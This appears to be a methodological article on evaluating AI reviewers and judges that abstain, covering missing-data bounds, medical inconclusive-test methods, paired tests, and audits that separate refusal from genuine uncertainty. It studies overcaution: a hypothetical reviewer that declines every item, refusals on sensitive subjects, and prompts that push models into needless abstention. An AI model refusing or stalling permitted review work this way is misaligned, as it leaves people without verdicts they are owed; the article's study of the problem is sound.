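On the 50 items that E judged, E was right 94% of the time and A 90%. Both figures are correct for these items however E chose them. Extending E's four-point lead to the whole set assumes that E would lead by the same amount on the items it skipped. That assumption is reasonable if a network fault removed verdicts at random, but much less so if E skips items it finds hard.

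A judged all the items, so its verdicts offer a partial check. A was right on 45 of the 50 items that E judged but only 37 of the 50 that E skipped. E therefore probably skipped harder items, though the gap could be chance (Fisher's exact test on the two groups gives a $p$ of about 0.07). Even if they are harder, it is unclear whether the complete-case result favours E, because E's accuracy might have fallen more or less than A's on the skipped items.

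Some methods use A's verdicts to estimate E's missing verdicts. E was right on 43 of the 45 judged items that A got right, and on 4 of the 5 that A got wrong. If the same rates held on the skipped items, E would be right on about 35 of the 37 that A got right and 10 of the 13 that A got wrong. E's overall accuracy would then be about 93%, or 11 points above A's. The lead grows from 4 to 11 points because A's errors on the skipped items are known, while the method assumes that E would avoid most of them, based mainly on the five judged items that A got wrong.

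Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on methods for handling these results in medicine. They note that filling each gap with a single value often understates the uncertainty. Multiple imputation reflects the uncertainty better by filling the gaps many times with different plausible values. But every method depends on an assumption about why results are missing, and the data can't fully confirm it.

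Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption. If E had been wrong on every skipped item, its accuracy would be 47%, and if it had been right on every one, 97%. E is thus between 35 points worse and 15 points better than A, whose accuracy is 82%. The range is 50 points wide because half of E's verdicts are missing. In JudgeSense, the range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was likewise as wide as the share of pairs it had lost to refusals. D's accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, which puts it between 82 points worse and 18 points better than A.

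### How medicine treats inconclusive tests

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with unreadable scans and test results that are neither positive nor negative. Such results can make up as much as 40% of the total, according to the EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, which explains one item of a reporting guideline.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, separate invalid results from valid but inconclusive ones. An invalid result comes from a test that didn't work properly, such as one run on a contaminated sample, and repeating the test can often fix it. A valid inconclusive result comes from a test that worked but gave no clear answer, and repeating it should give the same result. For AI reviewers, failed calls and most malformed replies resemble invalid results, and declared uncertainty resembles a valid inconclusive result.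 Refusals don't fit either category well, because the call worked but the reviewer didn't judge anything.

In medicine, the simplest way to account for inconclusive test results is to add a row for them to the standard 2×2 table, which covers only positive and negative results in sick and healthy patients. The resulting 3×2 table for the selective reviewer from the first section, which skipped 30 of the 100 items, would look like this:

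| Output | Faulty items | Good items |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 23 | 2 |
| Pass | 2 | 43 |
| Abstain | 15 | 15 |

A reader can calculate any preferred measure from these six numbers. The results differ a great deal.

| Treatment of the 30 abstentions | Faulty items caught | Good items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 23/25 = 92% | 43/45 = 96% |
| Count them as rejections | 38/40 = 95% | 43/60 = 72% |
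| Count them as passes | 23/40 = 58% | 58/60 = 97% |
| Count them as errors | 23/40 = 58% | 43/60 = 72% |

The FDA advises against discarding these results because doing so will probably bias the estimates. As one option, it suggests reporting two sets of figures, the first counting inconclusive results as positive and the second counting them as negative, though it says this won't suit every study. These two sets correspond to the two middle rows. For D, they would be 100% and 0%, then 0% and 100%, which clearly don't measure D's judgement.

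The FDA also asks how many subjects a study planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. Researchers often omit such information. In systematic reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests, Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% had reported inconclusive results adequately.

#### Intention to diagnose

The last row of the table follows a stricter rule called "intention to diagnose". *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) applied it to CT scans of the heart's arteries. An unreadable scan counts as a missed case if the patient turns out to be sick, and as a false alarm if the patient turns out to be healthy. In the 26 of 120 eligible studies with enough detail to calculate results both ways, scans detected 98.2% of sick patients when unreadable scans were excluded and 92.7% when they were counted as errors. The positive likelihood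 ratio, which measures how strongly a positive scan indicates disease, fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

Other tests show gaps of similar size or larger.

| Test | Measure | Inconclusive results excluded | Counted as errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan of heart arteries | Sick patients detected | 98.2% | 92.7% | Schuetz and colleagues |
| CT scan for bladder cancer | Results that were right | 99% | 84% | Shinkins and colleagues |
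| Needle sample for breast cancer | Results that were right | 98.2% | 88.7% | *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (2022) |

For the breast samples, the figure that excludes inconclusive results (98.2%) is almost the same as the best case, which counts them all as correct (98.4%). This happens with any accurate test, because excluding missing results amounts to assuming they would have been as accurate as the rest. E shows the same pattern, with 94% under exclusion, 97% in the best case and 47% in the worst.

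Researchers have started to apply the rule to AI. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (2026) tested ChatGPT on 300 masses, 155 of them malignant. It counted inconclusive answers as misclassifications in the main analysis and excluded them in a second analysis.

#### The case against counting gaps as errors

*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) argues that intention to diagnose can be more misleading than excluding unreadable scans. Suppose the chance of an unreadable scan depends only on whether the patient is sick, not on what a readable scan would have shown. The readable scans are then a fair sample of the sick patients and a fair sample of the healthy ones, so excluding the rest does not bias either detection rate.

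The paper simulates a test that detects 70% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, with a tenth of its results missing. Excluding the missing results recovered both figures almost exactly, while counting them as errors, a method called intention to diagnose, gave about 61% and 79%. In a re-analysis of the 26 heart studies, the paper's own model and simple exclusion both put the share of healthy patients correctly cleared at about 87%, compared with 76% under intention to diagnose.

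The argument is correct within its limits, but every simulation assumed the condition that makes exclusion work, so the simulations can't show whether real scans meet it. A reviewer that abstains when unsure almost certainly doesn't meet it, because the verdicts it withholds are the ones most likely to have been wrong. A reviewer that refuses everything on a sensitive topic might come closer to meeting it, if its verdicts on that topic would have been about as accurate as its other verdicts.

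Even when the condition holds, exclusion can distort overall accuracy. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the 40 faulty items and passes 60% of the 60 good ones, so it is right on 72 of 100. If it then skips half of the good items at random, it is right on 54 of the remaining 70, or 77%. Neither rate has changed, but the faulty items, which it judges more accurately, now make up 57% of the total instead of 40%.

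Intention to diagnose treats an abstention as a pass on a faulty item and as a rejection on a good one. No working panel could apply that rule without already knowing the answers, and the result is best read as a lower bound. Shinkins and colleagues suggest counting inconclusive results according to what happens to the patient next. In the bladder cancer study, patients with an unclear scan would still need an examination with a camera, just like those with a positive one. Counting unclear scans as positive left the share of cancers detected at about 95%, but only 58% of patients counted as positive then had cancer, compared with 99% when unclear scans were left out. The equivalent for a panel is to count a skipped item as a rejection if it goes back to its author, and as a pass if it goes through.

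### Shifting denominators in VERITYGATE

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) shows how easily these choices can enter a results table unnoticed. The study tested a program that checks AI-written explanations of credit-card recommendations. The program accepts a claim only if the evidence, names and numbers cited for it appear in the data behind the recommendation and the evidence is of the right type. To see whether people agreed with the program, Gupta asked three raters to judge 25 claims as "yes", "no" or "unclear".

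According to Gupta's text, an item was removed if any rater marked it "unclear". The published table instead drops "unclear" votes separately for each comparison, so the number of items varies from 21 to 25. The reported average agreement between raters is 74% "on the 25-item sample", but no pair of raters is compared on more than 23 items. If an item counted as a disagreement whenever either rater in a pair voted "unclear", the average would be 64%.

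The same data allow worst-case bounds for each rater's agreement with the program.

| Rater | Published agreement | "Unclear" counted as disagreement | "Unclear" counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 15/23 = 65% | 60% | 68% |
| Rater 2 | 13/25 = 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Rater 3 | 9/21 = 43% | 36% | 52% |

In this case the missing votes can't change the order, although Rater 3 could tie with Rater 2. The published percentages alone don't establish this, but simple arithmetic does. With more missing votes, comparing each pair of reviewers on a different set of items could produce a circle, in which the first reviewer beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

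The main results have a similar problem with denominators. Gupta's headline measure is the share of claims that pass the check. When the program returned failed claims to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for one round of repair, this share rose from 52.1% to 54.3%. But the number of accepted claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, because the model made fewer claims in total (about 12.3 instead of 13.7). Gupta planned from the start to report both numbers, so readers can see that the higher pass rate came with less usable content.

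When the program could not read any claims in an explanation, that explanation added nothing to the numerator or denominator of the pass rate. This happened in 16 of 900 cases after repair, so it had little effect. If a model's output were never readable, its pass rate would be 0/0 and it would have zero accepted claims per explanation. The failure would be visible only in the second figure.

### Ties and repeated items

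The exact McNemar test is a special case of the sign test, which counts how many comparisons favour each side and ignores ties. Items that both reviewers get right or both get wrong are ties. A missing verdict is not a tie, because nobody knows which side it would have favoured, but a program that stores the difference as zero will treat it as a tie. For A and E, $p$ would stay at 0.69 because the test ignores zeros, but the average difference would shrink from four points to two because the average would include 50 added zeros.

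Splitting ties evenly between the two sides is worse. If a program did this with all 100 of D's missing comparisons, D and A would each get 50 wins, and the usual formula would put D's win rate at 50%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. This would look like fairly precise evidence that the two are equal, even though it contains no verdicts from D.

A grader can also produce ties while giving a verdict every time. Gupta had GPT-4o compare 150 pairs of explanations, one written with the full evidence and one without, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4o never declared a tie, but in 66% of pairs it changed its preference when the order changed. It chose the explanation shown first in 83% of calls, so it must have done so both times in all 99 inconsistent pairs. A grader that always chose the first explanation would have full coverage and, like D, would rank any two systems equal.

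Gupta's averages imply that GPT-4o favoured the explanation written without the evidence in 44 of the 51 consistent pairs, and the other explanation in 7. A sign test gives a $p$ of about 0.0000001. GPT-4o couldn't see the evidence, so this shows a preference for the prose, not a judgement of its accuracy. Reporting the test alone would also leave out that the 44 pairs are only 29% of the 150.

The test also makes $p$ too small by assuming that the comparisons are independent. The 150 pairs came from only 17 customer spending profiles, each used up to nine times with different goals and models. If one profile's data suit one style of explanation, that style may do better in several pairs.

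In the worked example, the panel beat A by 6 to 1, with a $p$ of 0.125. If the test set contained every item twice with trivial changes, the split would become 12 to 2 and $p$ would fall to 0.013, making the result significant even though the duplicates add no new information.

The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws whole sources at random, with replacement, until the new set has as many sources as the original, keeping both reviewers' results for every item from each source drawn. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference between the reviewers varies. Gupta did this 10,000 times for the claims, drawing whole explanations, and got an interval of 0.4 to 4.1 points for Sonnet's gain from repair. But three explanations share each spending profile, so drawing whole profiles would have been more cautious and might have produced an interval that included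 zero.

Abstentions need the same care because refusals often cluster on a few topics. Fifty refusals from one document are closer to one observation than to fifty.

### A procedure for comparing reviewers that abstain

The most important step is to write down, before anyone sees the verdicts, the question, the comparison that answers it and how each kind of missing verdict will be treated. The definition of the denominator needs particular care. Gupta's preregistered plan defined the pass rate as a share of "generated claims", but the program that read the claims skipped malformed ones, so in practice the rate was a share of the readable claims. Gupta had not kept the raw output, so nobody can now find out how many claims the program skipped.

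The plan can also set a limit on failures. Gupta's rule was to stop a run if more than 5% of calls to the provider failed, and to find the cause before starting again. A similar limit on abstentions would catch D within the first few items.

The next step is to test coverage separately. For each item, the analyst records which reviewers gave a verdict. A gave a verdict and E didn't on 50 items, and the reverse never happened. McNemar's test on this 50–0 split gives a $p$ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Reporting this result first keeps readers from mistaking a difference in coverage for a difference in judgement.

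When both reviewers abstain on some items, the Stuart–Maxwell test can compare all three outcomes (right, wrong and no verdict) at once. Let $d_1$ be the difference between the two reviewers' numbers of right verdicts, and $d_2$ the difference between their numbers of wrong ones. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of items on which the first reviewer has outcome $i$ and the second has outcome $j$. Then

$$X^2 = \begin{pmatrix} d_1 & d_2 \end{pmatrix} S^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

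where the diagonal entry $S_{ii}$ is the number of items on which exactly one of the reviewers has outcome $i$, and the off-diagonal entry is $-(n_{12} + n_{21})$. For A and E, $d_1$ is 82 − 47 = 35 and $d_2$ is 18 − 3 = 15. The entries of $S$ are 43 and 19 on the diagonal and −6 off it. This gives an $X^2$ of 50.3, far above the 6.0 needed for significance with three outcomes.

The test shows only that the two reviewers' outcomes are distributed differently, not which reviewer is better. Here the difference is mostly E's abstentions, which the coverage test had already detected. The test is more useful when two reviewers have similar coverage, because one might abstain on some cases it would have got wrong while the other abstains on cases it would have got right.

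After that, the analyst can compare the reviewers on the items that both judged, report the number of discordant pairs, and state that the result applies only to those items. The worst-case bounds belong next to this result. If both bounds favour the same reviewer, the missing verdicts can't change which one did better on the full set of items. If the bounds favour different reviewers, as they do for E, it helps to calculate how many of the skipped items E would need to judge correctly to match A. E needs 35 of the 50, or 70%, to reach A's total of 82. Someone who knows why E abstained can then consider whether that accuracy is plausible.

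If the penalty for skipping an item is known, errors and abstentions can be combined into one score. Let a wrong verdict have a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of $c$. A's 18 errors total 18, and E's 3 errors and 50 abstentions total 3 + 50$c$, so E has the lower total when $c$ is below 0.3. A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference. For each item, the analyst subtracts A's penalty from E's, then repeatedly resamples the items (or whole sources, if items repeat) with replacement and adds up the differences. The intervals below are approximate and assume independent items.

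| Cost of an abstention | A's total cost | E's total cost | E minus A | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3 | −15 | −23 to −7 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 8 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 18 | 0 | −8 to +8 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 28 | +10 | +2 to +18 |
| 1 | 18 | 53 | +35 | +24 to +46 |

In the last row, an abstention counts as an error, and the difference of 35 matches the 39–4 split. In the first row, an abstention carries no penalty, which rewards E for avoiding hard items, and the difference of −15 matches the 2–17 split. Counting abstentions as errors therefore sets the penalty at 1, and assuming that E would always have been right sets it at 0. People who make either choice usually don't state the penalty it implies.

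The right penalty $c$ for each abstention depends on what happens to an item after a reviewer skips it, and setting it too low can produce absurd results. D skips all 100 items, so it makes no errors and its total penalty is 100$c$. D therefore beats A whenever $c$ is below 0.18.

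## Telling refusal from real uncertainty

Reviewer D's 100 abstentions have the same effect on the panel whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If D always replies "cannot determine", it may lack something it needs, such as the specification a program should follow. It may be able to judge the items but avoid committing itself, or it may object to the content and decline politely. The instructions may also make abstaining the safest reply, for example by warning that a wrong verdict is worse than none.

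When a reviewer abstains on only some items, an auditor can look for a pattern. Abstaining mostly on medical items suggests an objection to the content, while abstaining on items with missing attachments suggests a lack of evidence. D's replies never vary, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal a pattern. The auditor has to change something about the task and see whether the replies change.

The table lists seven changes and what each explanation would lead one to expect.

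| Change | D lacks evidence | D avoids commitment | D objects to the content | The instructions favour abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add items with obvious answers | Verdicts on those items | Abstentions | Verdicts if the items are harmless | Verdicts on some of them |
| Allow only "pass" or "reject" | About as accurate as guessing | Better than guessing | More refusals | Better than guessing |
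| Supply the missing evidence | Verdicts | Abstentions | Abstentions | Mostly abstentions |
| Reword the instructions | Abstentions, or guesses | Mostly abstentions | Abstentions | Verdicts |
| Replace sensitive content | Abstentions | Abstentions | Verdicts | Abstentions |
| Ask for confidence | Low on every item | Higher on items it gets right | Refusals, or unrelated to abstaining | Higher on items it gets right |
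| Ask for reasons | Names what is missing | Vague | Mentions harm or policy | Repeats the instructions |

Several causes can act at once, so the auditor should make one change at a time and use the same items throughout. The auditor should also run the original prompt a second time, because replies can change by chance. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) sent each of 293 requests to an AI judge twice and got a different verdict on 20, even at temperature zero. If a second run of D's prompt again produces 100 abstentions, even a few verdicts after a change are informative.

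### Items with obvious answers

A known-answer item has an obvious correct verdict. If the specification asks for a function that adds two numbers, one item could contain a function that adds them and another a function that subtracts them. The auditor needs items with correct code and items with faulty code, since a reviewer that passes everything would get all the correct ones right. These items contain everything D needs to reach a verdict, so if D still abstains, lack of evidence is probably not the reason.

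Correct verdicts on such items show that D can return a verdict, but they show little about how well it would judge harder items. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) had AI verifiers score descriptions of videos of simple puzzles, such as an object hidden under shuffled cups. Some wrong descriptions had a visibly wrong start, while others had the right start and end and were wrong only in the middle. In the six combinations of model and puzzle that met the study's criteria, the verifiers scored the correct description above one with a wrong start 85% to 96% of the time. They scored it above one that was wrong only in the middle 46% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

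A sensible test starts with obvious items and gradually makes them harder. If D judges the easy ones but stops giving verdicts at some level of difficulty, real uncertainty becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Forcing a choice

The most informative test is usually a second call that allows only "pass" or "reject". It should start a new conversation, so that D doesn't see its earlier abstention. The auditor then compares the verdicts with ground truth.

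Suppose D is right on 50 of the 100 items, passing 30 of the 60 good ones and rejecting 20 of the 40 faulty ones. Coin tosses would do as well on average, so D's abstentions withheld nothing useful, at least under this prompt. If D is instead right on 80, passing 50 of the good items and rejecting 30 of the faulty ones, its abstentions withheld verdicts almost as accurate as A's, which are right on 82.

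If D knows the right verdict on a share $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a - 1$$

If D gets 80 of the 100 verdicts right, $k$ is 60%, and if it gets 50 right, $k$ is zero. These estimates are imprecise with only 100 items. With 80 right, the 95% interval for $k$ runs from about 42% to 73%, and with 50 right, $k$ could still be as high as 19%.

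The formula fails if D favours one answer. A reviewer that always answers "pass" would be right on 60 items, and the formula would overestimate the share of items it knows at 20%. The auditor should therefore check good and faulty items separately, or better, use matched pairs, such as a correct and a buggy version of the same program. If a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, a reviewer that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 25% on average.

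Weng and Huang used this kind of scoring and found that the reply format can hide a model's ability. They made pairs of videos with the same start and end, and asked models to choose between the same two descriptions for both videos. Each description was correct for one video. When they read the answer from the model's probabilities for the two answer letters, four models were right on 49% to 53% of single videos, which looks like guessing. The models got both videos right in only 2% to 9% of pairs, because they usually gave the same answer twice. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, three of them got 70% to 100% of pairs right, and the fourth got only 25%.

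A one-word forced choice could make D look incapable in the same way. But reasoning doesn't always help. Reasoning brought no significant gain on 400 natural videos, where the models first had to find the relevant event. When the wrong description denied that the event had happened, reasoning lowered accuracy by about 23 points for two of the models. An auditor should test D both with and without reasoning before concluding that it can't judge.

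### Changing the wording or removing the option

The forced choice shows whether D can judge. To find out whether the option to abstain causes the abstentions, the auditor can compare prompts with and without it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison on 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that was either true or false given some statements. With "Unknown" as a third option, three models chose it for 34.5% of the problems on average. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points, since "Unknown" was always wrong. On a rerun without that option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems on which they had abstained.

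"Triangular" and "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining as well as expressing real uncertainty.

Their results support real uncertainty at least as strongly. By the formula above, 66% accuracy means the models knew the answer to only about a third of the problems they had skipped. The figures for the harder problem set show that the models were also more accurate on the problems they still answered. The last column follows from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

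| Model | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Share answered "Unknown" when offered | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 61.9% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 38.6% | 88% |

So the models mostly skipped problems that were hard for them, but they skipped too many.

"Unknown" is also ambiguous in these problems because, in the original datasets, it is the correct label when the statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Ling and colleagues left those problems out of the main test, but a model that chose "Unknown" may still have been giving a wrong verdict about the logic rather than abstaining. This might help explain why models rarely used the option (0.2% to 7.4% of the time) on ordinary four-answer questions. "Cannot determine" has the same ambiguity in a review, because it can mean that D is unsure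 or that the specification doesn't settle the matter. The instructions should specify which meaning is intended.

Rao and Callison-Burch offered their judges two kinds of abstain option. On yes/no criteria, judges could abstain for lack of evidence but were told to do so rarely, and none ever did. On graded scales, they could also abstain when a criterion did not apply, and each of five judges abstained between 12 and 36 times. The wording may explain the difference, but the scales and the material differed too. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that offering one wording on both kinds of criteria would settle this, but they did not run that test.

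### Supplying the missing evidence

If D abstains because it lacks evidence, it should give verdicts once it has that evidence. In the worked example, A, B and C judge the same 100 items and are each right on 82, so the items probably contain enough evidence for most verdicts. A lack of evidence could still explain D's abstentions if D received less than the others, for example because an attachment failed to load.

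Pavlíček and colleagues traced evidence in this way for a fact-checking program built on Qwen 3.5, a small open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. The program checked 293 claims from three public datasets. For each claim, it selected up to eight passages, and the model answered "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". In the main test, the passages came from small collections of the evidence human annotators had used.

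The program answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the model's input included all the annotators' evidence, so missing evidence could explain at most one of the 34 errors. Based on the saved replies, the other 33 divide as follows.

| Where the "not enough information" came from | Claims |
|---|---|
| The model abstained | 15 |
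| The model gave another verdict, and the program's validation rules replaced it | 18 |

So software that ran after the model had answered produced more than half of the apparent abstentions. One rule required an extra check if a claim seemed to report what someone had said. It applied to a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the case "had been declared", and to a claim that revenue "goes to states" because "states" can be a verb. The check overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. Before testing D, an auditor should read its raw replies for verdicts that the program discarded.

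The 15 real abstentions suggest that the model applied a strict standard of proof. In one case, the claim was that a film was a horror film, and a passage described it as science fiction. The annotators counted this as a refutation, but the model abstained, which seems reasonable because a film can be both. In four other cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fake news site, and the model's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages did not cover the event itself. Another four cases needed a further step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. An AI model, Claude, proposed these finer categories after the results were in, and nobody has independently validated them, but the split between 15 and 18 does not depend on them.

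Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten judges from eight model families identical passages. Of 215 claims with a definite label, each judge ended with "not enough information" on 17 to 82, mostly because the judge itself abstained. These answers were concentrated on certain claims, with at least seven judges ending this way on 26 claims and none on 76. This suggests that something about the claims or passages led judges to abstain, but nobody had checked whether the evidence in this test was complete.

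Supplying evidence can also produce verdicts for the wrong reason. For 65 claims based on Wikipedia, the correct answer was "not enough information". The program was right on 49 when it searched the small collections, which often contained nothing on the subject, but on only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. In the wider search it found pages about the subject, and the model usually gave a definite verdict even though the annotators had found no evidence that settled the claim. A fair test of D therefore needs a control in which D receives related text without the decisive fact. If D gives verdicts in both conditions, the extra text has made it more willing to answer but not necessarily better informed.

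Conversely, an auditor can remove evidence from items that a reviewer normally judges. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* used such a test and warns that models may still answer correctly from memory. A verdict without evidence is therefore not clearly a mistake. Using items about invented people or programs would reduce this problem.

### Replacing sensitive content

To test whether a reviewer objects to an item's content, the auditor can change the item's subject and keep the rest. Suppose the item is a program that models the growth of a dangerous virus and contains an error in a loop. The same code, with new variable names and comments, could model the growth of a savings account. If D rejects the savings program but abstains on the virus program, it probably abstained because of the subject.

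This needs few items because D abstains on every original, so replies can only change from an abstention to a verdict. Six verdicts on the neutral versions are enough for significance in an exact McNemar test ($p$ = 0.03). The originals should be rerun at the same time, in case the provider has changed the model.

The rewritten item may be easier to judge or may lose a detail that matters. If Reviewer A is as accurate on the rewritten items as on the originals, a change in difficulty is less likely to explain D's verdicts. The result may also apply only to the words tested, since one alarming term might be enough to cause a refusal. A provider's refusal flag, which Bellibatlu and colleagues record separately from malformed replies, would make the test unnecessary, but a refusal worded as "cannot determine" may have no flag.

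### Confidence and answer probabilities

A reviewer that abstains because it is unsure should have low confidence when forced to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether this holds for AI models. They first asked 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and no option to abstain. They recorded the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer and, in a separate call, its stated confidence on a ten-step scale. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and fitted

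$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{Conf} + \beta_D\,\text{Diff})$$

where Conf is the confidence from the first round, Diff is a measure of the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the alternative explanations they tested. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all the models, although it was worse than the answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Strengthening the signals associated with confidence made it abstain less often, and weakening them made it abstain more often.

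This finding and that of Ling and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Confidence may determine which items a model skips first, while the prompt affects how many it skips. Models also respond differently to the same encouragement to abstain. When Kumaran and colleagues told models it was "better to be safe than sorry", Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of the questions.

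The auditor can't fit the equation to D's ordinary replies if they are all abstentions, because any threshold above D's highest confidence would fit perfectly and $\beta_C$ could take almost any value. The auditor has to make D's replies vary, and can use the method from the last phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. They told the models to abstain only when their confidence was below a given threshold, and then varied the threshold. If D abstains because it is unsure, it should start to give verdicts as the threshold falls, beginning with the items on which it is most confident. If D abstains because it objects to the content, changing the threshold should have little effect.

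Some systems also return a probability for each permitted answer. D may choose "cannot determine" every time but give it a probability of 51% on one item and 99% on another. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, when judging whether a chatbot had recovered from its errors, the judge Jev tended to give "not applicable" a higher probability when more people had chosen that answer (a rank correlation of 0.62 over 25 dialogues). A log that keeps only the final answer would lose this useful information.

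High confidence doesn't always mean that a reviewer should have given a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* describes cases in which a judge is confident of one side even though there is good evidence for both. The judge should then report the conflict, but a rule based on confidence alone would miss these cases.

### Asking for reasons

If D is asked why it abstained, its explanation may be wrong. Ling and colleagues asked models whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the problem had no answer. They gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every problem had an answer. The ambiguity of "Unknown" may have encouraged this wrong answer.

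The reasoning a model writes before its answer can be more useful. Ling and colleagues used a separate program to read the reasoning behind the "Unknown" answers and found that in 40.6% of cases it had already reached the right label. This figure is approximate because the program often misread such reasoning.

Pavlíček and colleagues found similar contradictions in fact-checking. One claim stated that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The validation rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". In the test of ten judges, 27 of the replaced verdicts contradicted all of the judge's confident assessments of the passages. In 19 of those cases, the assessments pointed to the correct label, so an auditor who read the full replies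 could have recovered many of the lost verdicts, though eight would have been wrong.

A reviewer's stated reasons for abstaining are most useful for choosing the next test. If D writes that the specification is missing, the auditor can supply it and check whether D then gives a verdict.

### Do models abstain where people would?

These tests can show that D is able to judge, but some abstentions are correct, and identifying them requires an outside standard. Human raters' notes help provide one for the dialogues that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test error recovery. Jev's abstentions on these dialogues roughly matched people's "not applicable" answers. People gave that answer in 29 of 125 ratings, mostly with a note that the chatbot had made no error. The other judges mostly abstained on the same dialogues as Jev. Abstaining here was mainly a correct observation that there was no error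 to recover from.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger set of questions to test whether models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, lack necessary details, or depend on opinion or recent events. For some of the maths and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the background information needed to answer them and kept the originals as answerable versions. They tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge decided whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

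The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on a dataset of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even though the training made them more accurate on answerable questions. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

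These models were answering questions, not reviewing answers, and newer models may behave differently. If the results carry over to reviewers, models are more likely to answer too often than too rarely. A reviewer that abstains on every item would then be unusual, and the cause would more likely be its instructions, the content or the surrounding software than well-founded doubt. D would get 100% recall on this benchmark, and only its precision would reveal the problem. Any similar test for reviewers therefore needs answerable twins.

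### Items with no single right verdict

Survey designers face a similar problem when they decide whether to offer a "don't know" option, because without one, undecided people still have to choose. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes evidence that people struggle with forced comparisons, hesitating, contradicting themselves or reporting low confidence. One person said of such a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The paper argues that forced answers misrepresent these people by treating choices made in conflict or indifference as firm preferences.

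Forced ratings of AI output can mislead in the same way. Eight of Jev's abstentions concerned whether a chatbot's reply was factually correct, and most of these replies contained few facts to check. One was a list of invented superpowers. The human annotators could not abstain, and six of the eight replies have the highest label, meaning that all pertinent facts are included and there are no errors. Anyone who scored Jev against those labels might conclude that it had failed to recognise excellent work.

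*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies items for which a rater could reasonably accept more than one rating. Two reviewers may agree that both "pass" and "reject" are defensible, but when they have to choose, one passes the item and the other rejects it. The paper measures this habit as

$$\beta = \Pr(\text{would also accept the positive rating} \mid \text{chose the negative one})$$

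When judges rated the fluency of summaries, $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so the same forced answer meant different things from different judges. An answer of "not fluent" nearly always ruled out "fluent" when it came from a judge at the low end, but did so less than half of the time when it came from a judge at the high end.

This matters when someone chooses a judge by how often it agrees with people. In experiments on 11 rating tasks, the judge that agreed best with people's forced ratings performed up to 31% worse in later use than the one chosen by comparing all the ratings each side considered reasonable. In one case, the worse choice added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries. However, the experiments did not record which ratings people would have considered reasonable and relied on a range of assumptions based on the judges' behaviour, so the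 size of the effect among real raters is uncertain.

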